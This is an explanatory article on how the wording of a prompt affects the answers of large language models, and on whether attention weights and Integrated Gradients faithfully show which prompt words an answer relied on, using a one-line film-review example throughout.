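# How the wording of a prompt changes attention and Integrated Gradients attributions in large language models

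## Why prompt wording matters and how its effect inside a model is studied

A large language model is a program that continues text. It takes a prompt, which may contain an instruction, material to work on and examples, and produces an answer piece by piece. People can word the same request in many ways, and the answer sometimes depends on the wording. Researchers call this prompt sensitivity. They can measure it by counting the answers that change. They can also look inside the model to find out which words of the prompt an answer relied on, and whether those change with the wording too. The main tools for looking inside are attention weights and Integrated Gradients. Attention weights record how much the model draws on each earlier word while processing a later one. Integrated Gradients divides the credit for an answer among the words of the prompt, and each word's share is its attribution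 score.

### From prompt to answer

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that the model learned in training to represent it. The embeddings pass through a stack of transformer layers. In each layer, attention heads carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and then a small network processes each position separately. Both steps add their results to a running vector at each position instead of replacing it. This running sum across the layers is called the residual stream.

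The model converts the final vector at the last position into logits, one number for each token in the vocabulary. A standard function turns the logits into probabilities. The model then picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

A gradient gives the rate at which an output, such as the logit of "positive", would rise or fall if each number in the input changed slightly. Gradient methods work on embeddings instead of the words themselves because embeddings can be changed by small amounts. For example, there is a point halfway between the embeddings of "superb" and "fine", even though no token lies there.

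The chat models that most people use have gone through instruction tuning, which is extra training on requests paired with good responses. Without it, a model is as likely to continue a question as to answer it. Chat software also wraps each conversation in a chat template, a fixed set of markers that show where the system text, the user's message and the reply begin. Users don't type these markers, but they are tokens and can receive attention and attribution.

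### How often rewording changes the answer

Rewording a prompt can change the grades given by model judges, which are language models that evaluate the output of other models. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave five such models a set of judging prompts, each in its original form and in four paraphrases. One version asked whether a response was understandable, another whether it was "clear and easy to comprehend". They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Repeated runs of an unchanged prompt scored 0.89. Across paraphrases, agreement fell to 0.24 according to the paper's text, or about 0.40 if one averages its table of results. Both figures are well below the 0.80 reached by human annotators who worked from the same reworded instructions.

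Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) give a more cautious estimate in *JudgeSense*. They gave 25 judges 880 items in two wordings each, and also repeated the prompts unchanged to subtract each judge's disagreement with itself. After this correction, rewording lowered the rate of identical verdicts by 0.181 when judges rated a summary's coherence from one to five, but by only 0.034 when they picked the more relevant of two passages. Merging the five coherence ratings into "high" and "low" removed nearly three-fifths of the drop, so much of it came from small shifts along the scale.

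Other studies found that wording had little effect. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, posed ten moral scenarios in two wordings each to five frontier models, and every model gave matching verdicts on 90 to 100 percent of the pairs. With only ten pairs, each rate is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) used 262 paraphrased decision prompts and found no statistically reliable shift in the behavior of four models. These results conflict with the judging studies less than they appear to. Madur counted raw matches, whereas kappa discounts matches expected by chance, and wording has little room to change a yes-or-no verdict on a clear-cut case. The yes-or-no format cannot fully explain the difference, though, because Subasic and colleagues also found low kappa on yes-or-no questions.

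Measured sensitivity to prompt wording also depends on how researchers score answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argued that much reported sensitivity comes from rigid scoring, which marks a correct answer wrong when it arrives in an unexpected form. Across 12 prompt templates, the accuracy of the model Gemma-2 on a set of science questions had a standard deviation of 0.28 when they compared the probabilities of the answer options, and 0.005 when a second model judged whether the written answer was right. This is a serious objection to the older literature, but individual answers can still change with the prompt when overall accuracy stays steady. In the same study's human check, 73 percent of questions were consistently right or consistently wrong under all 12 templates, and the rest varied with the template.

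Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *What Language Adds, and at What Cost*, saw the same pattern in models that answer questions about pathology slides. Paraphrasing changed 8 to 23 percent of the answers but not the overall accuracy, because gains on some items cancelled losses on others. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, traced 54 percent of the variability on individual examples to the interaction between a wording and the example it accompanied. A given wording is therefore seldom best or worst on every example, which is a good reason to compare what happens inside the model example by example.

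The effect also depends on the kind of rewording. In *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), the most harmful type of paraphrase lowered accuracy by an average of 0.38 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and at most 1.18 points for six open models, but by 5.66 points for GPT-5 run with minimal reasoning. Typos and spacing errors lowered every model's accuracy by between 6 and 10 points. Wording seems able to affect results more on open-ended tasks. In *AlienBench* (2026), which has models imagine an alien creature, Mistral Large 4's mean novelty score ranged from 5.16 to 7.97 across six wordings, though some of that spread must be chance because each reworded prompt had only ten responses.

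Better models still have this problem. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested late-2026 models on easy questions in groups of four close variants. The top five models answered 96 to 98 percent of prompts correctly on a single try, but on average they solved only 85.8 percent of groups when all 16 attempts, four per variant, had to be correct. Among the 12 best models, most groups with any failure had exactly one variant that failed. The test does not isolate the effect of wording, because some variants rename things or alter a picture, and requiring 16 correct attempts lowers scores regardless of wording. Still, when a model solves three variants of an easy question and fails the fourth, it is hard to conclude that it simply lacks the skill.

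### One review, three instructions

A small example will serve from here on. The material is a one-line review, "The plot was thin but the acting was superb", and the instruction comes in three forms:

- (A) "Classify the sentiment of this review as positive or negative"
- (B) "Is this review positive or negative?"
- (C) the same as A, preceded by "You are a film critic"

These are prompt variants, which are different wordings of one request meant to leave the task unchanged. The review is useful because its evidence is mixed. "Thin" counts against the film, "superb" counts for it, and "but" suggests to an English reader that the second half should weigh more. Variant B paraphrases A. Variant C adds a role, which can have effects that paraphrasing doesn't. In the pathology experiments of Zhang and colleagues, a single persona line changed the accuracy of one model, Qwen3-VL, by a statistically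 significant amount, while paraphrasing alone did not.

Someone who compares A, B and C inside a model can ask whether the output, the attribution or the computation changed, three questions that are easy to confuse. The output is the answer, or the logits behind it. The attribution is the division of credit among the words. The computation is the work of the model's internal parts, such as which attention heads carry the information in "superb" to the position where the answer appears. The *Week 7* course notes from Bau Lab, a research group that studies the internals of neural networks, distinguish attribution from computation. Input attribution concerns which inputs mattered, and circuit analysis concerns which components computed the output.

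The model's answer, the attribution scores and the components that produce the answer can each change without the others. Suppose the logit of "positive" exceeds that of "negative" by 0.2 under A and falls short of it by 0.1 under B. The answer flips, yet each word of the review may have almost the same score as before, because the two logits are close under both prompts. Or A and C may both yield a confident "positive", while some of the attribution moves from "superb" to "critic" under C. One group of heads may also carry "superb" forward under A and another group under B, while the word's score stays the same. Any edit to a prompt alters some of the arithmetic, so the test is whether the same components do the same job. Finally, scores can shift just because C has five more words than A, so the attribution is divided among more words.

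Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, tried to connect internal change to output change mathematically. Let h be the model's internal vector for a prompt at some layer, Δh the difference between the vectors of two prompts with the same meaning, g the gradient with respect to h of the log-probability of the correct answer, and Δ log p the resulting change in that log-probability. For small differences,

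Δ log p ≈ g · Δh, and therefore |Δ log p| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖Δh‖.

If either factor on the right were close to zero, rewording could hardly affect the answer. Liu and Chu found that in Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, the distance ‖Δh‖ grew from near zero in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank across the same layers, but the product still rose. They concluded that language models move prompts with the same meaning apart, whereas an image classifier they examined tended to move pictures of the same class closer together.

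The measurement is informative, but the conclusion needs care because an upper bound permits a large change in the answer without causing one. If Δh is at right angles to g, the prompts' vectors can be far apart while the answer does not change, at least to first order. Vectors in the residual stream also tend to grow longer with depth, which inflates any raw distance between them, and the first-order approximation is only safe when that distance is small. Liu and Chu showed that forcing Δh to zero at a chosen layer reduced sensitivity, but this is to be expected because the later layers then start from the same vector.

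### The basic experiment

Most studies of wording and attribution follow the same steps, starting with writing the variants and checking that they ask for the same thing. This check is difficult. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of their benchmark partly because one template had swapped the meanings of the two answers, which inflated disagreement for every judge. Their current audit requires that both wordings request the same set of answers, give each answer the same meaning, keep to the task's vocabulary, and differ more than trivially, but it cannot prove that two instructions call for the same judgment.

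Next, the researcher runs every variant through an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The researcher keeps the chat template and all other settings fixed, and repeats one unchanged prompt to measure how much the numbers vary when the wording stays the same.

Attribution methods also need a target score, the single number they explain. For the film review, a natural choice is the logit of "positive" minus the logit of "negative" at the first position of the answer. But variant B might lead the model to begin "The review is". The first position would then hold "The", and the target score would compare two words that the model was not about to produce. The scoring problem that Hua and colleagues described therefore applies to attribution too.

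Once the target is fixed, software computes the scores. Attention weights come from an ordinary run of the model, while Integrated Gradients computes gradients at many points along a path from an uninformative input to the real one. The last step is to compare the prompt variants by matching up tokens or pooling them into parts such as "instruction" and "review", and then measuring how stable the scores are.

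Most of this is impossible with closed models, because their providers return only text, sometimes with the probabilities of a few likely tokens, and not attention weights or gradients. Integrated Gradients also requires running the model on blends of embeddings that correspond to no text, so they can't be entered as a prompt. An outsider can still delete "superb" from the prompt and see whether the answer changes. The Bau Lab notes list such deletion tests among the methods that need no gradients, but warn that a sentence with a missing word is an unnatural input.

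As a result, behavioral studies cover the strongest commercial models, while studies of model internals tend to use small open ones. The largest model Liu and Chu examined had about four billion parameters. Whether findings about the internals of these small models also hold for the commercial ones is mostly conjecture.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Suppose the scores for variant A give most of the credit to "superb". A reader will probably approve, since a person would have picked the same word, and this makes the explanation plausible. It is faithful only to the degree that the scores reflect what the model actually used, and a reader's approval is not evidence of that.

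Plausible and faithful explanations differ most clearly when a model makes a mistake. The Bau Lab notes give the example of a model that continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are". A person knows that the verb should agree with "key", so a display that highlighted "key" would look sensible. If the plural "cabinets" misled the model, however, a faithful display would highlight "cabinets", which looks odd but reveals the source of the error. The notes also describe a 2018 study by Adebayo and colleagues, in which some popular methods for explaining image classifiers produced similar pictures whether the network was trained or had random weights. Such pictures could look convincing but could hardly show what the network had learned.

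Stable scores across prompt wordings are therefore not good in themselves. A method that always gave the highest score to the most emotional adjective would be perfectly stable, picking "superb" under A, B and C regardless of what the model did. If the model relies on different words when the instruction changes, a faithful method should give different scores.

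## What attention weights show about a prompt and what they cannot explain

Attention weights are the easiest measurement to take inside an open-weight model, because the model computes them on every run. They also look simple to interpret, since each one is a fraction that belongs to a pair of tokens. Researchers have argued since 2019 over whether a large weight on a word means that the word mattered to the answer.

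### How a head computes its weights

At each position, an attention head turns the current vector into three shorter ones: a query, a key and a value. The head compares the query of the position that is reading with the key of every position it may read from, and the comparison decides how much of each value it takes. With the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of three matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is

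softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V,

where d is the number of entries in a key vector.

For a single reading position, the head takes the dot product of the query with each key and divides it by √d, which keeps the scores from growing with the number of dimensions, d, in the vectors. Softmax then turns the scores into attention weights, usually written α, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head's output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight.

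Attention weights must add up to one, so when one token's score rises, the weights of all the other tokens fall, even if their own scores stay the same.

Models that generate text from left to right also use causal masking, which stops each position from attending to later ones. If the instruction comes before the film review, information can flow from the instruction to the vector at "superb", but not back. Moving the instruction to the end reverses the direction.

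Causal masking skews average attention weights toward early tokens. Suppose that a head spreads its attention evenly over the tokens available at each position in a four-token prompt. The first position can attend only to itself, the second splits its attention between two tokens, and so on. Averaged over the four positions, the first token receives a weight of 0.52 and the last 0.06, a difference that comes entirely from the mask. Averaging over all positions therefore tends to make the model appear to attend strongly to whatever opens the prompt.

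### From weights to an attention share

A model with 32 layers of 32 heads produces 1,024 tables of weights for one prompt. To compare prompts, researchers usually reduce them to an attention share, the summed weight that falls on one segment of the prompt. For a segment S and a reading position r, averaged over L layers and H heads, it is

share(S) = (1 / LH) × Σ α(r, j), summed over all layers, all heads and all tokens j in S.

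Fixing r removes the bias toward early tokens that comes from averaging over readers, but r must match the word being explained. Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* that the model computes queries only for the newest position at each step of generation. For the first word of the answer, r is therefore the last token of the prompt. In a chat model this is usually a template marker, but it is still a suitable choice because the prediction takes place there. For the next word, r is the position of the first generated token. If the model answers "positive" and a researcher measures attention from the position of "positive", the result describes how the model chose the following word, not how it chose "positive".

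Averaging attention weights over heads loses information. If one head of 32 gives "superb" a weight of 0.9 and the other 31 give it 0.01, the average is 0.04. Some researchers take the maximum over heads instead, which keeps the 0.9, but the maxima do not add up to one, so they cannot be read as shares. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) warns that the two choices can give very different explanations. In one of its examples, a film review classifier, the average and the maximum agreed that "popular" was the top word, but every gradient and deletion method tested disagreed.

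### Attention sinks

Many heads give much of their attention to a token with little content, often the first one in the prompt, which is called an attention sink. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports sinks in older language models such as BERT, in current ones, and in models that process images. A common explanation is that softmax makes a head's weights add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to collect still has to put them somewhere harmless. In line with this, *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) cites earlier work that describes sinks as biases in the keys that carry no information.

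Attention sinks have little to do with meaning. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) notes that they persist even in strings of random tokens. The same paper tracked the first token through Llama-2-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. The token's attention weight was low in the earliest layers and jumped around layer 2, where its internal vector also became much longer.

Sinks also vary in strength and position. *Surgery* (2026) found a strong sink in the first head of layer 32 of Llama3-8B-Instruct and a weak one in the first head of layer 1, so averaging over layers mixes heads that behave very differently. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) found that two chat-template tokens in a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model acted as sinks along with the first token. It also found further sinks at much later positions in the middle layers,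 though not every model has these later sinks.

A single attention sink can distort an average. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) measured how attention falls with distance in several small models. In a Llama model with one billion parameters, the average weight at a distance of 95 tokens was about an eighth of its level at five tokens, but at exactly 100 tokens it was 3.7 times that level. They traced the increase to cases where the token 100 places back was the first in the text, and excluded that distance from their analysis.

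Attention sinks can produce a false difference between two prompts. Suppose that under variant A of the film-review prompt ("Classify the sentiment of this review as positive or negative"), the last position gives 0.70 of its attention to a start marker, which acts as the sink, 0.12 to the instruction and 0.18 to the review. Under variant B ("Is this review positive or negative?"), the figures are 0.60, 0.16 and 0.24. The instruction's and the review's shares are both a third higher under B. Removing the sink and rescaling the remaining weights to add up to one gives 0.40 for the instruction and 0.60 for the review under both prompts.

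The distortion is worse in a model without a start marker or a fixed template, because the first word of the prompt may then become the sink. That word is "Classify" under A and "You" under C, which begins with "You are a film critic". The instruction would lose much of its share under C just because another sentence precedes it. A segment's share also depends on how many tokens it contains.

A head that moves weight from the sink to the review is probably adding more to the residual stream. Leaving out the sink and rescaling the other weights hides this, so it seems best to report the shares both with and without the sink.

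### Tracing attention through the layers

Averaging attention weights over layers means treating each weight as attention to a single word. This is roughly accurate in the first layer. In later layers, the vector at "superb" also contains information that earlier layers moved there from "acting" and "but", so a head that attends to that position receives a mixture of information from all three words.

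*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed attention rollout to trace mixed token representations back to the input. The residual stream carries each position's own vector forward, so rollout first mixes each layer's attention matrix A, usually averaged over heads, with the identity matrix I. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) writes the result as 0.5A + 0.5I. Multiplying these matrices layer by layer sums the weights of all routes from an input token to a later position.

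In a hypothetical example, a two-layer model receives a prompt of three tokens, "thin", "superb" and a final marker. Each row lists the attention weights from one position to the three tokens.

| Reading position | "thin" | "superb" | marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, "thin" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 1, "superb" | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Layer 1, marker | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Layer 2, marker | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

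Mixing in the identity matrix turns the last row into 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. "Thin" then contributes 0.1 × 1 to the marker directly, 0.3 × 0.3 through "superb", and 0.6 × 0.25 through the marker's own layer-1 vector, for a total of 0.34. The total for "superb" is 0.30, even though it had three times the weight of "thin" in layer 2. This is partly because "superb" attended to "thin" in layer 1, and partly because causal masking lets the first token attend only to itself, so any credit that reaches it stays there. In a deep model, this favors the first token, whatever it is.

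Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats attention weights as pipe capacities and finds the largest flow from an input token to a later position. Its running time grows with the fourth power of the prompt's length, while rollout's grows with the square.

Rollout assumes that attention and the residual stream contribute equally at every layer, and it ignores the value vectors and the small networks between attention layers. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026), which uses the method, states that "influence" in the paper refers to propagation through attention, not to how the hidden vectors evolve. Lan and colleagues add that summing over every route accumulates many weak and indistinct signals in a deep model. In their test on Llama 3.1-8B, rollout located answer words only slightly better than chance.

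### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should roughly agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They tested models that classify text, answer questions and compare sentences. Most of these models used a single attention layer on top of a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that processes text word by word in both directions.

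They ranked the words of each text by attention and by gradient, then compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and class. Measuring importance by deleting one word at a time gave similar figures, from 0.05 to 0.44. When they replaced the LSTM with a simple encoder that handles each word separately, agreement with gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. This is probably because an LSTM blends information from the whole text into every position, so the attention weight on a position no longer reflects only the word there.

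Long texts contain many irrelevant words whose importance ranking is close to random, and this lowers τ. Jain and Wallace acknowledged this, but pointed out that gradients and deletion generally agreed with each other much better than either did with attention, even though the same noise should have lowered that agreement too.

For the other test, they replaced the attention weights without changing the rest of the trained model. Shuffling the weights at random often barely changed the output. They then searched, text by text, for weights as different as possible from the originals that kept a classifier's prediction within 0.01 of its original value. In one negative film review, the original weights were concentrated on "waste" and the substitutes on "was", with effectively the same prediction. The search often succeeded, but for positive diagnoses of diabetes from hospital notes, changing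 the weights did change the output, perhaps because those predictions depend on a few telling words.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested only whether attention weights rank the inputs to the attention layer by importance. Those inputs may already combine information from several words. They set the highest weight to zero, rescaled the others, and checked whether the classifier's decision changed. In a model that attended over sentences, usually ten or fewer, the decision stayed the same in 84 to 90 percent of cases both when they did this and when they removed a random sentence instead. Removing one sentence can leave the decision unchanged if others support it too, so they also removed items one at a time, starting with the highest ranked, until the decision changed.

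If attention ranked well, this should happen quickly. But in every model with an encoder that mixes neighboring words or sentences, ranking by gradient achieved this first at least 1.6 times as often as ranking by attention. In models without such an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better. This fits Jain and Wallace's result with the simple encoder, and suggests that much of the problem comes from the mixing before the attention layer.

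Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accepted the evidence that attention weights agree poorly with gradients, but objected to how Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights. A trained model computes its attention weights using parameters learned jointly with the rest of the model, whereas Jain and Wallace bypassed those parameters and set the weights separately for each text. An average film review has 179 words and the model outputs a single number, so it is unsurprising that many sets of weights give the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention may be an explanation without being the only one.

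"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed four tests, one of which trains the model with all attention weights forced to be equal. If the model does just as well, it did not need attention, and the dataset cannot be used to settle whether attention explains the model's predictions. With equal weights, the F1 score, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes dataset, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on the dataset of business and world news. The paper therefore dropped the two news datasets that Jain and Wallace had used.

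Another test is to retrain the model from eight random starting points and see how much the attention weights vary by chance. They varied widely for patients without diabetes, which makes the strange weights that Jain and Wallace found for such cases less remarkable. They hardly varied for short film reviews from the SST dataset.

To address their main objection, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained an adversary, a complete model that imitates the original's predictions while keeping its attention as different as possible on every text. This was harder than changing the weights text by text, but on all four remaining datasets they trained adversaries with F1 scores close to the original's and attention weights at an average distance of more than 0.4 from the original's, out of a maximum of 0.69.

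The remaining test hands a set of weights to a simple network that sees each word in isolation, and checks how well it can classify with them. The F1 scores were:

| Origin of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short reviews (SST) | Long reviews (IMDb) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| The original LSTM model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
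| A trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

Weights from the original model helped on every dataset, but the adversary's were worse than equal weights on both sets of reviews. The learned weights evidently contain information about which words matter for the task. This does not show that they explain a particular decision, because a word can be a good clue in general without being the one the model relied on in a given text. The reply also does not remove the original worry, because a complete model can make the same predictions with quite different attention.

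Almost all of this evidence comes from recurrent classifiers with one attention layer, and the type of attention may also matter. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang, 2022) estimated how much information each internal vector carried about the model's output. With an LSTM and additive attention, an older design that scores words with a small network, the most attended vectors tended to be the most informative. This link was weaker with dot-product attention, the type transformers use. However, the classification tests used a version of dot-product attention without queries, so the result is only weak evidence about language models.

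### What changes in a transformer

The classifiers of 2019 combined all their information about the text in one weighted average just before the output. A transformer instead has many attention heads in each layer, which work in parallel and may attend to different words. Each head adds its output to the residual stream, and the small network after each attention layer, called an MLP, can strengthen or cancel what the heads added. A single attention weight is therefore one of thousands of factors that affect an answer.

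Even within one head, the weight is only half of what matters, because it multiplies a value vector. Suppose that "acting" and "superb" have the same value vector in some head, (2, 0), and that "plot" has (0, 1). With weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the head's output is

0.1 × (2, 0) + 0.6 × (2, 0) + 0.3 × (0, 1) = (1.4, 0.3).

Swapping the weights of "acting" and "superb" leaves the output at (1.4, 0.3), so every later step receives the same input and the answer cannot change. A display of the weights would still suggest that the model's focus had shifted from "superb" to "acting". Rewording the prompt could cause such a swap. Separate matrices produce keys and values, so two tokens can have the same value but different keys, and a new instruction that changes the query can then favor one key over the other.

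Identical value vectors are rare, but in a long prompt different weights can give the same output without them. Brunner and colleagues proved in 2020 that once a prompt has more tokens than a value vector has entries, infinitely many sets of weights give the same output. *On explaining with attention matrices* (Naim and Asher, 2024) restates the proof and adds the requirement that the weights still sum to one, which takes one more token. If value vectors have 128 entries, a common size, then in any prompt of at least 130 tokens some weights can rise and others fall without changing the weighted average. The film review is too short for this guarantee, but many real prompts are long enough.

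### Weighting attention by vector length

A common correction, norm-weighted attention, multiplies each attention weight by the norm (length) of the vector it scales. Kobayashi and colleagues introduced this method in 2020. The score of token j is α(j) × ‖W v(j)‖, where α(j) is the token's attention weight, v(j) is its value vector, and W is the matrix that maps the head's output into the residual stream.

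Norm-weighting works well for sinks. Across the models in *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026), the value vector at the sink was typically 3 to 10 times shorter than an ordinary one in the same head. If a sink has a weight of 0.70 and a vector of length 0.2, its norm-weighted score is 0.70 × 0.2 = 0.14. "Superb", with a weight of 0.10 and a vector of length 1.6, scores higher, at 0.16.

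However, a norm measures a vector's length, not its direction. If "thin" adds (−0.5, 0) and "superb" adds (0.5, 0), both score 0.5 even though their combined effect is zero. Swapping the weights of "acting" and "superb" still swaps their scores, because their vectors are identical and so have the same length. Removing the sink could also change the head's output a little, because its short value vector tends to point slightly away from those of other tokens.

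### Formal arguments and a recent intervention

Lopardo and colleagues tried to settle the matter by mathematics. They studied a classifier with one attention layer and no MLP, simple enough for an exact formula for the gradient of its output f with respect to the embedding e(t) of a word. With one head, it is

∇f = α(t) × [ WᵥᵀWₒᵀ + (1/√d) × Wₒ(v(t) − v̄) × Wₖᵀq ],

where Wᵥ and Wₖ produce the values and keys, Wₒ is the output layer, q is the query and v̄ is the weighted average of all the values. The first term in the brackets covers what happens when the word's value changes. The second covers what happens when its key changes and attention shifts toward or away from it.

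The formula partly explains why attention and gradients often agree to some extent, since α(t) multiplies the rest of the expression. But the bracket can be small, and it can be positive or negative, whereas an attention weight is never negative. "Thin" and "superb" could have equal weights even though "thin" pushes the output toward "negative" and "superb" pushes it toward "positive". If the output layer maps a word's value to zero, the word contributes nothing through its value, however large its weight. Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradient and deletion methods are more informative than the weights alone, but they caution that the formula may not hold for deeper models.

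Naim and Asher defend attention as an explanation. They accept that many sets of attention weights can give the same output, but argue that these sets share a common part. Their method isolates it by removing whatever part of the weights has no effect on the head's output. They call what remains efficient attention. Sets of weights that give the same output have the same efficient attention, so different efficient attention would have led to a different output. Naim and Asher also claim to prove that efficient attention is never negative and so remains a proper set of weights.

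This last claim is false. Suppose three tokens have the single numbers 0, 1 and 2 as their values, and attention weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. The only changes to the weights that preserve both their sum and the output are multiples of (1, −2, 1). Removing the weights' component in that direction leaves approximately 0.82, 0.33 and −0.15. The output is still 0.03, but one weight is negative. The common core exists and is unique, as they say, but it need not be a division of attention among the tokens.

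Efficient attention is unique for a given head output, but two different head outputs can lead to the same answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversaries had to match only the final prediction. Naim and Asher report that the efficient attention of the adversarial weights is very close to that of the originals, though their proof does not guarantee this. In another experiment, they replaced each weight with one minus that weight. This changed the predictions, so attention clearly has effects in these models, but such a drastic change is weak evidence about the small shifts that a rewording might produce. Naim and Asher tested only the recurrent and other simple classifiers of the 2019 dispute, not transformers.

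Dangal and Shakya tested whether attention to function tokens (articles, prepositions and punctuation marks) helps small generative language models use earlier text. They added a constant to these tokens' attention scores before the softmax, in every head and layer, which raised the average attention to them by 16 to 24 percent. Predictions did not reliably improve in GPT-2 or the one-billion-parameter Llama. OPT-1.3B's predictions improved at short distances but got worse at longer ones. A three-billion-parameter Llama's predictions got worse, though this was tested on only two random seeds. Inserting new commas at clause boundaries harmed GPT-2's predictions less than inserting random words did. Dangal and Shakya infer that function tokens matter because of what their vectors contain, not how much attention they receive.

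The intervention shows that the total attention a class of tokens receives is a poor measure of how useful those tokens are. It does not show whether particular heads need to attend to particular tokens, because increasing attention in every head at once may help some heads and disrupt others. The increase in attention was also confirmed only at a distance of five tokens, so the null results at longer distances are weaker evidence.

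Their other argument against attention does not hold up. Attention falls off less with distance in OPT than in Llama, so if attention helped retrieval, OPT should retrieve distant facts better. They report that OPT-1.3B did retrieve facts from 80 tokens back better than the one-billion-parameter Llama, by 84 percent to 58.5 percent, but they say this contradicts what one would expect from attention.

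### Comparing attention between two prompts

Suppose that, after removing the sink, the instruction has a share of 0.30 under A and 0.45 under B, and the answer flips from "positive" to "negative". The shift in attention is a real change in the model's computation, measured exactly apart from rounding. At the last position, the heads on average mixed the contents of the prompt in different proportions. The shares alone are not enough to tell whether this change contributed to the flip, and it may have had no effect, as the swapped weights of "acting" and "superb" show.

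Low weights can support firmer conclusions than high ones, because a token's norm-weighted score is an upper limit on how much a head passes on from it. If that score is close to zero for "thin" in every head and layer, the last position received almost nothing directly from the position of "thin". The word could still have influenced the answer, because its content may have reached the last position through another position.

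One way to test whether the shift in attention caused the flip is to run B again while forcing the heads to use the weights they had under A. This partly meets Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to arbitrary weights, since the model produced these on a real prompt. If the answer stays "negative", the shift was not necessary for the flip, and the cause probably lies in the value vectors or elsewhere. If it returns to "positive", the shift in weights caused the flip in that setting. But the instructions in A and B contain different tokens, so only the weights on the review carry over directly, and the experimenter must decide how to divide the rest.

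Researchers can also block attention from the last position to "superb", much as Serrano and Smith set weights to zero, or delete the word from the prompt. These interventions can give different results. Blocking attention may leave the answer unchanged because other positions already contain information from "superb", while deleting the word removes that information from all of them.

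## How Integrated Gradients assigns credit to the words of a prompt

Deleting words to see whether the answer changes takes a separate run of the model for each word. Software can instead compute gradients for all the words' embeddings at once by working backward through the model after one ordinary run. A single gradient can miss a word that matters, so Integrated Gradients (IG) adds up many of them.

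### Saturation

The function f(x) = min(x, 1) rises with x until x reaches 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 its gradient is 0, so the gradient gives x no credit, even though x is the only input and moving it from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. Researchers call this problem saturation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced Integrated Gradients, uses the same function as an example.

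A language model can saturate in several places. If the target score is the probability p of one of two answers, its gradient contains the factor p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.001 when p is 0.999. When p is close to 1, this factor alone makes the gradient tiny for every word of the prompt. Using a logit as the target score avoids this factor, but the softmax inside an attention head saturates in a similar way when the head gives nearly all its weight to one token.

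Integrated Gradients (IG) tracks the gradient along a path from an uninformative input, the baseline, to the real input. For example, suppose the function is min(x, 1), the baseline is 0 and the real input is 2. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5. IG multiplies this average by the distance of 2 to give x a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output.

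### The formula and its axioms

For an input x with many entries, a baseline x′ and an output F, the score of entry i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt.

Here t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. The integral is the average gradient for entry i along the straight line between them, and the factor in front is how much that entry changes from the baseline to the real input.

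Sundararajan and colleagues defended the formula with axioms, properties that they thought any attribution method should have. They had found that experiments could not separate the faults of an attribution method from those of the model or the altered inputs. Their sensitivity axiom requires a nonzero score for an entry if the input and the baseline differ only in that entry and produce different outputs. The plain gradient violates this axiom in the example above. A companion axiom requires a score of zero for any entry that the function does not depend on. Implementation invariance requires the same scores for any two networks that produce the same output for every input, even if they compute it differently. Completeness requires the scores to add up to F(x) − F(x′).

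Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let g(t) be the output at point t on the path. By the chain rule,

g′(t) = Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ,

where the sum covers all entries. Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x′). Integrating the right side gives the sum of the IG scores. The theorem needs an output without jumps, which mixture-of-experts models, where each token passes through only some of the network's parts, do not guarantee.

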